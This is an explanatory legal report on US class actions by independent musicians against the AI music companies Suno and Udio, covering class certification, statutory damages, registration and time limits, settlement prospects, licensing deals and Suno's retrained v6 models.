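Judge Alsup called *Bartz* "the classic litigation that should be certified" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification*. The class covered books that Anthropic had downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic took about five million copies from LibGen and two million from PiLiMi, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy*. The company objected that damages on that scale could be ruinous, but Alsup wouldn't refuse to certify the class for that reason.

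Alsup dealt with identification by limiting the class to a list of works. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner also had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The lawyers could then match Anthropic's files to the Copyright Office's records. Alsup refused to certify a class for a third collection, Books3, because the information identifying its files was much less reliable.

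The final list had about 480,000 works, or roughly 7% of the number of files Anthropic had downloaded. Duplicates and books that weren't registered in time explain some of the drop. The share could be even lower for independent music, since a commercial publisher is much more likely to register a book than a part-time musician is to register a song.

A similar list could still work in the cases against Suno and Udio. Audio fingerprints would identify the files, and the ISRC could replace the ISBN. Justice's lawyers write that class members have ISRCs for their songs, though the class definitions don't require them. The lawyers would still need other records to find out who owns each composition.

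Justice's case is also harder than *Bartz* because he wants a class for the training itself, and no court has yet decided whether Suno's training was fair use. In *Bartz*, Alsup had already ruled that training on books was fair use, so the class could concentrate on the pirated copies. Certification would still give Justice a lot of bargaining power. Anthropic agreed to settle less than six weeks after Alsup certified the class.

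### What went wrong in *Schneider v. YouTube*

In May 2023 another California judge, James Donato, refused to certify a class led by Maria Schneider, a Grammy-winning jazz composer. She had accused YouTube of protecting large companies from piracy through its Content ID system while denying smaller creators the same help.

Donato thought copyright cases were generally poorly suited to class actions because each one depends on its own facts. The court would have had to decide who owned each work, whether someone had infringed it and whether YouTube had a licence. The parties disagreed about the licence even for Schneider's own music, which YouTube said it had licensed through her publisher.

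Suno will almost certainly cite this decision, but Schneider complained about videos that many people had uploaded, and each upload could raise its own questions about infringement. Justice accuses one company of copying millions of songs for one purpose. That removes much of the difficulty of proving infringement, but he still faces the same problems over ownership and licences.

### The undecided class against Google

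The next major ruling may come from the consolidated case over Google's generative AI. Authors and visual artists asked for class certification in October 2025, in Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025). Before the hearing, Judge Lee, who is also hearing the lyrics case against Anthropic, told them to state exactly which classes they wanted. Their definitions had apparently changed during the case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee instructs Plaintiffs in AI copyright suit v. Google* (2026).

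At the hearing on 20 February 2026, Lee seemed unsure that so many authors and artists, possibly thousands, could be sorted into workable classes. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reports that Google's existing licences for content on its platforms were a central issue. Suno and Udio don't have Google's years of user agreements across search, video and other services, so licences should be less of a problem for Justice.

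The day before, Lee had paused discovery until she decided on certification. On 5 December, *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's running list of developments, still showed no ruling. The delay of more than nine months suggests she doesn't find the question easy, though it gives little indication of which side will win.

In July another California judge was inclined to refuse certification to artists who accuse Meta of letting advertisers use their work. *Meta Nears Beating Cert. Bid By Artist Suing Over IP In Ads* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that she was concerned about commonality and typicality. Like Schneider's, that case involves infringement by many different outsiders, which limits its value as a precedent for Suno.

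### What is left for musicians who never registered?

For musicians who never registered their work, Justice's cases now offer mainly the YouTube claim. His lawyers had described their subclass as artists who couldn't register, but they formally defined it as Tennessee residents whose identities Suno had used, whether or not they had registered anything. The subclass therefore never included unregistered musicians living in other states.

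The subclass relied on the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act. When Suno challenged that claim, Justice's lawyers said they had cited the Act by mistake and had meant to claim unfair competition under Tennessee's judge-made common law. According to Loeb & Loeb, they used their written reply to Suno's motion to ask for the change, but Saylor held that this was the wrong way to amend a complaint. He dismissed the claim on 20 August 2026. The lawyers had not filed a proper motion to amend by then, and nobody has reported one since. Hellerstein had dismissed the equivalent claim against Udio in May and refused in August to reconsider.

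Justice could still ask to add the common-law claim, but it might not help much. Suno would argue again that federal copyright law overrides it, and that argument applies to unregistered songs too. A claim that Suno misled listeners about who made a song would have a better chance than one based only on unfair copying.

The DMCA Class is more useful because it covers the whole country and has no registration requirement. The lawyers support leaving registration out by citing a 2010 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. Saylor hasn't ruled on the point.

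Musicians can also register now. The definition of the Registered Works Class sets no deadline for registration, but a judge could impose one, as Alsup did in *Bartz*. Registering late can greatly reduce what a musician recovers.

A settlement could include unregistered songs even if a trial couldn't. Freelance writers who sued publishers and electronic databases reached a settlement that covered unregistered articles, and in 2010 the Supreme Court held that the registration rule doesn't take away a court's power to approve such a settlement. But a year later the Second Circuit rejected the writers' settlement. The settlement capped the total payment and, if the money ran short, would have cut the payments for unregistered articles first. The writers who represented the class all had some registered work, so nobody had bargained solely for writers who had none.

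Justice and his companies own registered songs, so they are in much the same position. Judge Vargas, who is hearing his case against Udio, may therefore want a separate plaintiff and separate lawyers for musicians who have registered nothing. The Second Circuit's decision isn't binding in Massachusetts, but Judge Saylor could well share that court's concern.

### Could a judge certify only the shared questions?

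A judge could also certify a class for particular issues and leave the rest for later. Chang (2026) proposes this in New York University's *Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law*. She argues that most AI copyright classes will fail because too many questions differ between members and because courts can't easily tell who belongs or who suffered harm. She wants judges to use Rule 23(c)(4) to decide the basic questions of liability first, even if neither side asks them to.

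In Justice's case, a judge could certify a class to decide only whether Suno's training was fair use and whether downloading from YouTube violated the DMCA. If Suno lost, it couldn't argue those points again against any member. Each musician would then have to prove ownership and damages. If Suno won, the ruling would bind everyone who had stayed in the class.

The Second Circuit allows an issue class even when the case as a whole would fail the predominance test, so an issue class may work better in New York than in Massachusetts, where the law is less settled. But it would do little for a musician with one registered song, because litigating the remaining issues could easily cost more than the song is worth. It would help most if it pushed Suno to settle with everybody.

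A judge might instead decide fair use before considering whether to certify a class. The Second Circuit ordered this in 2013, when it set aside the certification of a class of authors suing Google over its scanning of books. Google had argued that many authors benefited from the project and didn't want the lawsuit to succeed. Udio could say the same of musicians who use its software. If Udio won on fair use before certification, the result would formally bind only Justice and his companies, but other musicians would have to persuade a court to rule differently.

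### What does signing up do?

Filling in the lawyers' form tells them who a musician is and how to reach them. But Hagens Berman warns on its website that sending information doesn't create an attorney-client relationship, and that anyone who wants the firm to represent them must first enter into a formal agreement.

Musicians also don't need to sign up to belong to the class. If a judge certifies a class for damages, everyone who fits the definition is automatically a member. The lawyers must send members the best notice that is practicable, and each member can then choose:

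- **Stay in.** The member does nothing at this stage and shares in any settlement or award, usually after submitting a claim form. If Suno wins, the member loses too.
- **Opt out.** The person gets nothing from the class action but keeps the right to sue separately.

Class members who ignore a notice can lose their claims. In *Old Jericho v. Visa*, which Greenberg Traurig describes, petrol retailers sued over card fees and argued that they had never been part of the class in an earlier settlement. In 2026 the Second Circuit ruled that they had been, and that the settlement had ended their claims because they hadn't opted out in time.

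Signing up still has some practical value, because the lawyers can then contact the musician directly about a settlement and perhaps ask them to become a named plaintiff. An unregistered musician, or one who owns only a composition, could fill a gap that Justice leaves.

A musician who signs a formal agreement becomes a client. The agreement should explain what share of any money the lawyers keep if they win (the contingency fee) and who pays the expenses if they lose. In a class settlement, the judge sets the fee instead, often between a fifth and a third of the fund, which usually reduces what is left for the members.

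The same lawyer can sometimes represent both a class and individual clients. Greenberg Traurig reports that in 2026 the First Circuit upheld a settlement for workers at a Massachusetts hotel in which one lawyer had represented both, because nobody showed that the lawyer had sacrificed the class's interests to help the individual clients. Delgado could therefore represent individual musicians without automatically disqualifying herself, but Saylor would look closely at a deal that paid those clients more.

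### How long do musicians have to sue?

A copyright owner has three years to sue after a claim arises, and the same limit applies to DMCA claims. Courts in Massachusetts and New York generally start counting when the owner discovered the violation or reasonably should have. Suno never told individual musicians that it had copied their songs, so the parties could argue about each musician's starting date.

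Suno could argue that the three-year limit began with the labels' lawsuit of June 2024 or its own admission that August. It might also choose 2 April 2024, the date of an article, cited in Justice's complaint, that asked whether Suno had trained on copyrighted recordings. Without an extension, a claim counted from that date would expire in early April 2027. Musicians could argue for a later date, such as the day they found their songs in The Atlantic's databases. Training a new model may also involve new copying, with its own three-year limit.

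The class actions give many musicians more time to sue on their own. Under *American Pipe*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision, filing a proposed class action pauses the time limit for suing for everyone in the proposed class. Suppose a musician's three-year limit began to run on 1 August 2024, the date of Suno's admission. About ten and a half months had passed when Justice sued on 14 June 2025. If Saylor eventually refused to certify the class, that musician would have just over two years left to sue alone.

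This protection has important limits:

- It covers only the people and claims in the proposed class. Justice's lawyers first accused Suno of circumventing YouTube's protection in September 2025, so the clock on that claim probably ran until then.
- Unregistered musicians don't fit the Registered Works Class, so they shouldn't assume that the clock has stopped on a copyright infringement claim they hope to bring after registering.
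- It usually ends when the trial judge refuses certification. In May 2026 the Fourth Circuit held that it doesn't continue during an appeal, according to Greenberg Traurig. That decision doesn't bind courts in Massachusetts or New York, but waiting for an appeal would be risky there too.
- It doesn't extend the time for starting another class action. The Supreme Court decided this in 2018, in *China Agritech v. Resh*, so musicians who waited too long could sue only for themselves.

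The lawyers could also narrow the class before asking for certification, for example by limiting it to songs with an ISRC. The time limit for suing would then probably start running again for anyone they left out, and those musicians might not notice. Signing up wouldn't stop it. A musician with a valuable catalogue would be wise to register it and get individual legal advice before April 2027.

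## How much could independent musicians receive?

If the class actions end in a settlement, an independent musician could plausibly receive from tens of dollars to about $3,000 for each song they registered in time. Unregistered songs would probably bring much less. The best comparison is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors and publishers are sharing about $3,000 a book. The $150,000 per song in Justice's original complaints is the legal maximum for wilful infringement, and Suno could not pay it to a large class. By early December 2026, nobody had reported any payment to musicians in the Justice or Woulard cases.

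### What a court can award

| Remedy | Amount | Does the musician have to register? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual damages and profits for infringement | The musician's loss plus the company's profit from the copying | Yes, before suing |
| Statutory damages for infringement | $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if wilful | Yes, and in time |
| Statutory damages for circumvention (Section 1201) | $200 to $2,500 per act | Possibly not |
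| Statutory damages for removing or falsifying copyright information (Section 1202) | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation | Possibly not |

The infringement figures come from Section 504 of the Copyright Act, which the law book chapter *Statutory Damages* summarises. The other two ranges come from Section 1203 of the U.S. Code, *Civil remedies*. Only Woulard's lawyers have made a Section 1202 claim, which offers the most money per violation under the DMCA. To win it, they would have to show that the company knew it was helping to cause or hide infringement.

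A musician can choose between actual and statutory damages at any time before final judgment. Actual damages would probably consist mainly of the licence fee Suno should have paid, which might be small for one little-known song. The rule on profits looks more generous, because under the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*, the musician has to prove only the company's gross revenue. The company must then prove its expenses and how much of its profit came from things other than the song, such as its engineers' work.

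Even so, one song's share would be tiny. If a court counted all of Suno's $300 million in annual recurring revenue as profit from copying and divided it equally among 20 million recordings, each recording would receive $15 a year. Most musicians who qualify for statutory damages would therefore do far better with those.

Within the statutory range, the jury or judge sets the amount they consider just. In 2009 a Boston jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum, a student who had shared 30 songs online, to pay record companies $675,000, or $22,500 a song. The First Circuit eventually upheld the award. A jury might award at least as much per song against a company that copied music to build a business.

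To get more than $30,000 a song, Justice would have to prove that Suno knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. His *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* quotes a Suno investor who called lawsuits from labels "the risk we had to underwrite". This shows that the investor expected lawsuits, but not that Suno thought it would lose them. Suno will say it honestly believed that training was fair use. The 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta make that belief seem more reasonable, although Suno had already built its early models by then.

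### Could a judge order Suno to delete the songs?

A judge can order a company to stop infringing and to destroy the infringing copies. Congress also let judges choose another "reasonable disposition" of the copies, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Remedies for infringement* (2001). For circumvention, a judge can order the company to modify or destroy a product involved in the violation.

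Justice wants Suno to delete the songs from its training datasets, its temporary storage and the weights of its models, and to let an outsider confirm the deletion. But his *First Amended Complaint* alleges that nobody can remove a song from a model once Suno has trained on it. If so, Suno could comply only by scrapping the model and training another without those songs.

Courts don't automatically order a defendant to destroy material, and Justice would have to show that money wouldn't be an adequate remedy. A judge might consider destroying a model excessive, and an order to delete the stored recordings seems more likely. Still, the possibility of losing a model could push Suno to settle, since its whole business depends on having one.

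### The registration deadline in Section 412

A musician can register a song just before suing, but by then it will often be too late to get statutory damages. Under Section 412 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, a court can't award statutory damages or legal fees for a published song if the infringement began before the owner registered it, unless the owner registered it within three months of publication.

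Suppose a singer released a song on 1 March 2022 and Suno first copied it on 1 May 2023. She would qualify for statutory damages if she had registered the song by the end of April 2023. If she registered it in June 2023, she could still seek an order to stop the copying, her actual damages and Suno's profits, but not statutory damages.

Registering an old song now therefore probably won't bring statutory damages for Suno's past copying. It may not help with later copying either, because courts generally treat repeated infringement of the same kind as one continuing infringement that began with the first copy. Musicians could argue that training a new model is a separate infringement, but they could well lose. For new music, the safest approach is to register within three months of release.

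Section 412 restricts damages under Section 504 and legal fees under Section 505. It doesn't mention Section 1203, which sets the damages for circumvention. So if a court finds that Suno broke the law against circumvention by stream ripping, a late registration shouldn't reduce what a musician can recover for it.

It isn't clear whether Justice's own songs qualify. His lawyers write that he and his companies have "duly registered" each song, but they give no registration dates in either infringement claim. The Copyright Office's public catalogue should show when they registered, but only Suno's records are likely to show when it downloaded the songs. If Justice registered too late, Suno could argue that he is a poor representative for other musicians seeking statutory damages.

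### Does an album count as one work?

Under Section 504, a court awards statutory damages for each work, however many times the company copied it. The section treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so a 12-song album might bring one award instead of twelve. The two courts hearing Justice's cases have to follow different precedents on this question.

In New York, judges look at how the copyright owner issued the songs. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the Second Circuit allowed only one award per album because the owners had issued the songs as albums, even though an online distributor had sold individual tracks. In a 2016 case against the founder of the website MP3tunes, the same court allowed an award for each song that the record companies had also made available individually.

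Massachusetts is probably better for musicians because the First Circuit asks whether each part has independent economic value. In *Gamma Audio & Video v. Ean-Chea* (1993), it counted the episodes of a television series separately even though the owner supplied them to shops only as a complete set. A song that people can stream by itself should easily pass that test. The court also held that registering several works on one form doesn't turn them into one work.

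The difference may matter less now that most musicians release music on streaming services, where listeners can choose single tracks. A musician suing Udio could argue that releasing an album this way is the same as issuing its songs individually. That argument would be harder to make for someone who sold an album only as a complete download or on vinyl.

### An illustrative example: an artist with 12 songs

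Imagine an artist who wrote and recorded 12 songs, registered eight in time and never registered the other four. Suppose Suno downloaded each song from YouTube once and trained on it. The table counts one award per song, even though the artist owns both the recording and the composition.

| Claim | Eight songs count separately | The eight count as one album |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement, not wilful | $6,000 to $240,000 | $750 to $30,000 |
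| Infringement, wilful | Up to $1.2 million | Up to $150,000 |
| Circumvention, all 12 songs | $2,400 to $30,000 | $2,400 to $30,000 |
| Circumvention, if only registered songs count | $1,600 to $20,000 | $1,600 to $20,000 |

The album rule doesn't change the circumvention figures, because those damages are counted per act, not per work. Suno might argue that downloading a whole playlist was one act, while the artist might argue that downloading the same song again was a separate act. The artist could register the remaining four songs and sue over the training, but would probably get only actual damages and profits for those songs.

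If Suno won on fair use, the infringement rows would fall to zero, but the circumvention rows could still apply. If the artist won both claims, a judge might not let them collect twice for the same loss, so adding the rows together could overstate the total. The artist could, however, seek separate awards from Suno and Udio if each company had made its own copies.

An artist who sued alone would also risk having to pay the defendant's legal fees, because judges can order the losing side in a copyright or DMCA case to pay the winner's.

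### What authors are getting from Anthropic

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion, plus interest, for more than 482,000 books. That is about $3,100 a book before deductions, which is roughly four times the $750 minimum for statutory damages and 2% of the $150,000 maximum.

The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were due in the week of 23 November and cover about 70% of each award. The rest will follow once Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund, which should happen in early 2027 according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026). The novelist Courtney Milan has confirmed receiving her first payment.

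*Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports a first instalment of $2,203.56 a book for nearly 450,000 books. If each book eventually brings about $3,000, the total will be about $1.35 billion, leaving around $150 million, plus interest, for the lawyers, the administrators and books whose ownership is in dispute. The lawyers' share therefore seems smaller than the fifth to a third common in class settlements.

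Some authors will receive less than $3,000 a book, because the default for most traditionally published books is an even split between author and publisher. Self-published authors who own all their rights keep the full amount. NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout* reports that the novelist April Henry has 22 books in the settlement, worth roughly $66,000 in total, but expects only about $20,000 or a little more. A musician who owns all the rights to their work would likewise keep the full payment, while one who worked with a co-writer or producer might have to share it.

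The settlement pays nothing for books whose owners registered them too late or not at all. The judge's conditions for listing a book closely followed Section 412, so the listed books generally qualified for statutory damages, which made claims over them worth much more than claims over unregistered books. Authors whose books aren't on the list kept their claims, but if they sued alone, they would usually have to prove their actual losses.

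### Is stream ripping like downloading pirated books?

Anthropic paid because it had pirated the books, not because it had trained on them. Once the class was certified, it faced a single trial over hundreds of thousands of books. If it had lost, the award would have been between about $360 million and about $72 billion.

Justice's case is similar in that Suno could have paid for licences or bought recordings, but downloaded music from YouTube for free. If Woulard's lawyers won their claim over Suno's stored library, musicians who had registered in time could seek the same damages as the authors, from $750 to $150,000 a work.

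But the pirate libraries had no right to share the books, whereas many musicians put their own songs on YouTube for anyone to hear. Suno can argue that it copied from a lawful source and, at worst, used the wrong method. If musicians won only on circumvention, they could get at most $2,500 per download, less than the authors are receiving per book. Settlements are usually well below the maximum, so a deal based on that claim alone would probably pay hundreds of dollars a song at best.

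The authors also had more bargaining power than Justice, who has neither a certified class nor a ruling that Suno broke the law. Suno would expect to pay less in a settlement because he lacks both.

### Could Suno afford to pay?

Nobody knows how many songs would qualify for a class of independent musicians. The table shows what Suno might owe for different numbers of songs registered in time:

| Songs | At the $750 minimum | At $3,000, as in *Bartz* | At the $150,000 maximum |
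|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $75 million | $300 million | $15 billion |
| 500,000 | $375 million | $1.5 billion | $75 billion |
| 1 million | $750 million | $3 billion | $150 billion |

Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in a June 2026 funding round, but the company can't spend its valuation. Music Business Worldwide reports that the round raised more than $400 million. Suno's $300 million in annual recurring revenue also has to cover staff, computers and payments to the labels that have licensed their music. Suno could probably afford to pay $75 million. Paying $300 million might take most of the new investment, and $3 billion looks impossible.

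Even minimum damages on the circumvention claim could be large, because the claim may cover unregistered songs. If Suno ripped ten million songs by independent musicians, damages at the $200 minimum would total $2 billion. A judge can reduce the total only if Suno proves that it didn't know and had no reason to believe it was breaking the law. A company facing damages that large may prefer to settle even if it expects to win.

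Other copyright owners also want Suno's money:

- Universal and Sony's second suit covers 60,202 recordings. At the minimum they would receive $45 million, and at the maximum $9 billion, which is more than the whole company is worth.
- The music publisher Round Hill says its damages could exceed $1 billion.
- The owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's rights want hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Atkins (2026), in *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.
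- GEMA is waiting for the German court to set its damages. Music Week's *PRS For Music joins Koda in Danish legal action against Suno* reports that the British society PRS has joined a Danish case and that the Canadian society SOCAN sued in September.

If Suno went bankrupt, musicians would probably have to share with these claimants whatever was left after any lenders with a claim on its assets were paid. Justice's lawyers therefore have a reason to settle before Suno runs out of money, even for less than a jury might award. They could also agree to payment in instalments, as the authors did. Suno might offer shares or future royalties to reduce the cash it needs, though a musician with a few registered songs may reasonably prefer cash.

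Anthropic could afford far more. Investors valued it at $183 billion when it settled, so the $1.5 billion was about 0.8% of its value. The same share of Suno's value would be roughly $44 million. That would be $440 per song if 100,000 songs qualified, or $330 if the lawyers took a quarter. The artist with eight eligible songs would get $2,640, compared with about $24,000 at the *Bartz* rate. If a million songs qualified, the artist would get $264.

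This isn't a prediction. Suno depends on music much more than Anthropic depends on books, so it might pay a larger share of its value to stay in business. But the number of songs in the class will affect each musician's payment at least as much as the legal maximum does. A broad class may put more pressure on Suno but leave less for each member.

Udio can probably afford to pay much less than Suno. It announced $10 million in funding when it launched in April 2024, though much less is known about its finances than about Suno's. Sony's second suit against Udio covers 30,117 recordings. If Sony won statutory damages on all of them, Udio would owe at least $22.6 million. Independent musicians might win a large judgment against Udio and never collect most of it.

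## Do licensing deals and newly trained models end the dispute?

Licensing deals and new models do not end the dispute, because neither pays most independent musicians for past copying. Suno and Udio have signed deals with several music companies, and Suno replaced all its models in September 2026. The deals help only musicians whose label, publisher or distributor has signed one, and some deals cover only future use. Suno's new models probably weaken the case for a court order against the company, though that depends partly on how much they derive from the old ones.

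### What the deals cover

| Deal | Who chooses to take part | Does it settle past use? |
|---|---|---|
| Udio and Universal, October 2025 | Artists, at least for remixes and imitations of their voices | Yes |
| Udio and Warner, November 2025 | Artists, for songs using their voices and styles | Yes |
| Udio and Merlin, January 2026 | Merlin's member labels and distributors | Not announced |
| Suno and Warner, November 2025 | Artists, for their names, voices and compositions in new songs | Yes |
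| Suno and BMG, August 2026 | Artists and songwriters | Yes |
| Suno and Believe (including TuneCore), September 2026 | Artists and labels | Not announced |

A right to opt in doesn't always include a choice about training. In its deal with Suno, Warner Music Group promised artists a choice over whether new AI songs could use their compositions, voices or identities, but it didn't list recordings. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said that Warner had "basically figured out which music to hand over" for training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026). A Warner artist may therefore be able to keep their music out of a remix tool but not out of training.

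Merlin's members can choose whether to join its deal with Udio, but a member is usually a label or distributor rather than a musician. Complete Music Update's *AI music creation platform Udio signs deal with indie label licensing body* (2026) notes that some Merlin labels sought broader consent from their artists for an earlier deal with ElevenLabs. Whether artists get a say in the Udio deal may depend on their label.

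BMG never sued Suno, but its licensing deal with the company also settles past use. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG* quotes the announcement, in which BMG promised payment to artists who choose to participate, "while also settling prior use" of its recordings and songs. This wording suggests the settlement covers the whole catalogue, including work by artists who decline the new licence. Those artists may have lost any claim over past training if their contracts let BMG settle claims for them.

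The Believe deal matters most to musicians without a label, because Believe owns TuneCore, a service they can use to put their music on streaming platforms. In April 2026 Believe started blocking songs made with Suno, and its chief executive called music from unlicensed models illegal. Believe now accepts songs from Suno's new models but hasn't extended this to songs from the old ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026). Believe also licensed its music to Udio in April.

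The companies have disclosed very little about payment. Brody says Suno gives its partners a share of its revenue and leaves them to divide it, but he wouldn't disclose the terms. Warner and BMG haven't said what individual creators will get, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*. RouteNote, citing Billboard, reports that Udio gave no details of its payment rates for Merlin's members or of any back pay.

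Licensing payments could be small. If Suno shared 20% of its $300 million in annual recurring revenue equally among ten million licensed recordings, each would earn $6 a year. The 20% share and the ten million recordings are assumptions.

### Which musicians the deals miss

WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026) reports that the singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, who co-chairs the Artists Rights Alliance, worries that the labels' deals leave out independent artists. The Merlin and Believe deals partly address her concern, but they don't help a musician whose distributor has no deal, or one who has posted songs only on YouTube.

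A musician may also have a deal with only one of the two companies. Merlin has licensed Udio, but Suno didn't name Merlin as a partner when it launched its new models. Merlin's members license recordings, and the composition has a separate copyright, so a songwriter whose work other people perform would need a deal through a publisher, such as BMG or Kobalt.

Even playing on a licensed recording doesn't guarantee a musician a share of the money. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they withheld AI settlement and licensing money from the musicians who played on their records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Musicians shortchanged by AI deals with labels, lawsuit alleges*.

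### Does opting in give up a claim?

Opting in through a distributor probably doesn't by itself give up a musician's claim in the class actions, but that depends on the terms the musician accepts. Believe (2026) says that artists who consent will be paid and have their rights protected. Suno's chief executive makes similar promises in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* (Shulman, 2026). Neither mentions past use or asks artists to release their claims. Since BMG did mention past use, the Believe deal may well cover only future use, but the contract may include terms that the press release leaves out.

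Permission to train a model in September 2026 doesn't normally excuse copying in 2023. To give up the earlier claim, a musician would usually have to agree to a release, which is a promise not to pursue it. A distributor can't release a claim that belongs to the musician unless the musician has given it that power, possibly in a contract signed years ago. Before opting in, a musician should check both the new terms and the existing distribution contract for:

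- a release or waiver of claims, especially over "past" or "prior" use
- a licence that starts before the date of the agreement
- permission for the distributor to settle claims on the musician's behalf
- a requirement to use private arbitration or stay out of class actions

Suno can make individual agreements with musicians before a class is certified. A judge can intervene if a company misleads potential class members into giving up their claims, but musicians are much safer if they read the terms before signing.

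Opting in could also affect any claim the musician keeps. Someone who has licensed a song to Suno would have little basis for asking a court to stop Suno from using it. If the licence pays $6 a year, Suno might cite that price as evidence of what the earlier copying was worth. This would matter most to musicians who registered too late for statutory damages.

Some musicians may have licensed their music to Suno by using its service. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie, for example, told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). Under its terms of service, Suno gets a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to whatever users submit and can train on it without asking again. The licence covers a demo the musician uploads, but it doesn't obviously excuse Suno for taking the same musician's album from YouTube.

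### What went into v6

Suno launched v6 on 9 September 2026 and said it was retiring all its earlier models, as it had promised when it settled with Warner. Brody says Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data, with nothing from Universal or Sony. At launch the licensed music came mainly from Warner, and Suno was starting to add music from BMG, Believe and TuneCore.

But Brody said the training data included "user data" as well as licensed music. Suno then explained that this meant users' preferences, not audio they had uploaded. Suno generates two versions of each song and uses signals about which one the user prefers. This explanation left open whether Suno had also trained v6 on songs generated by its older models.

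Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, mostly concerning its older models. They accuse Suno of copying recordings from before and after 1972, which US law treats separately, and of getting around YouTube's protection. They also allege that v6 learned from the older models' songs and from which of those songs users preferred. The labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree", according to MusicRadar's *Suno’s v6 is not a fresh start*.

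According to Engadget, Suno replied to the press that day that v6's training had included users' "creations and preference signals". If "creations" means songs that users generated, Suno has confirmed much of what the labels allege about the data, but it has not conceded that using the data was unlawful.

PayAuthors reports that in its formal answer of 20 October, Suno repeated its earlier admissions but denied the labels' remaining allegations, presumably including the one about v6. Suno also accused the labels of copyright misuse, that is, of using copyright to extend a monopoly over music. It would struggle to make that accusation against Justice, who is an independent musician.

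### How could v6 depend on the older models?

Engineers can pass on what an older model learned in several ways:

- **Weights.** They can continue training the old model instead of starting again. If Suno really trained v6 from scratch, it didn't do this.
- **Generated songs.** They can train the new model on the old one's output. Suppose an older model learned a particular style of steel guitar from independent country records. The new model could then learn that style from generated songs, without anyone copying the records again.
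- **Preferences.** They can train a separate program to predict which of two songs listeners will prefer, then adjust the new model to score well. That program would have learned from songs the old model made.
- **Tools.** They can reuse software that compresses or labels recordings. Suno hasn't said whether it rebuilt its own tools for v6.

Brody told Axios that Suno had used "technical and preference learnings" from its older models, which is good evidence that v6 depends on them to some extent. Almost no public evidence shows how much. Brody declined to explain how the models work when Engadget asked him for *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*. In discovery, lawyers could ask how many of v6's training files were generated songs, and experts could train a small model with and without those songs and compare the results.

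Even if v6 learned a lot from generated songs, the labels may struggle to show that this infringed their copyrights. The "poisoned tree" comes from criminal law, where courts can exclude evidence that police found through an unlawful search. Copyright law has no similar general rule. If a generated song copies nothing protected from a recording, training on that song doesn't copy the recording either. If a generated song in the training data repeated an independent musician's melody, and the musician owned the composition, they would have a better claim than a record company.

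### What the new models change in court

Retiring a model doesn't undo the copying done to train it, so if Suno loses on fair use, it will still owe damages for songs it copied for its older models. Saylor let most of Justice's case go ahead on 20 August, ten days after Suno announced that it would retire those models, according to Music Business Worldwide.

Justice's request for a court order is more vulnerable, because he has to show that money alone wouldn't be enough. Suno can now argue that it has stopped using the models Justice complained about. It has also capped downloads at 20 or 60 songs a month, depending on the subscription, which should reduce the number of Suno songs reaching streaming services. The cap doesn't apply to people who use Suno Studio, its production software.

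Justice can argue that a company that stops because of a lawsuit may start again afterwards. Courts are wary of this, and Suno still maintains that it was entitled to train on his songs. Retiring a model also doesn't require deleting it, and nobody has reported that Suno destroyed the old models or the recordings it trained them on. Suno would normally have to preserve both as evidence while the lawsuits continue, but a judge could still order it to delete them when the lawsuits end.

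The threat of an order to delete the older models now gives independent musicians much less bargaining power, because Suno could comply and keep selling v6. They would regain much of it if they persuaded a judge that v6 depends heavily on the older models and that the order should cover v6 too. The labels' theory could therefore be more useful for deciding the remedy than for proving a separate infringement.

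Udio's position is harder to assess. Universal Music Group (2025) announced that it and Udio would launch a new service in 2026, with models trained on licensed music. After the Warner deal, Udio told users they could keep using its existing models during the transition. Any argument that Udio has stopped the disputed conduct would depend on when it withdrew those models and what it used to train their replacements.

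### Do the licences prove that musicians lost a market?

The licences could help musicians show that unlicensed training harms a real market, which matters for the fourth fair use factor. But Suno's Brody told Axios that it is wrong to think of the Warner partnership "as a deal about the data", because its purpose is to develop new products. If a court agreed, the price Suno pays Warner would be weak evidence of what training data is worth.

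Udio would have more trouble making that argument. It told its users that it had licensed music from Warner and Universal "to train new models based on their data". Merlin also describes its deal with Udio as licensing its members' music for training.

Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026) points out that Suno was announcing licences one week and defending unlicensed training in court the next. That is awkward for Suno but not necessarily inconsistent, because a company may pay for a licence to avoid a lawsuit it expects to win. Federal evidence rules also generally prevent parties from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid or how much it was worth. Suno could cite these rules to try to exclude the Warner deal, and perhaps the BMG deal, as evidence. The Believe deal may be better evidence for Justice, since neither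 company called it a settlement and it covers self-releasing musicians like those he wants to represent.

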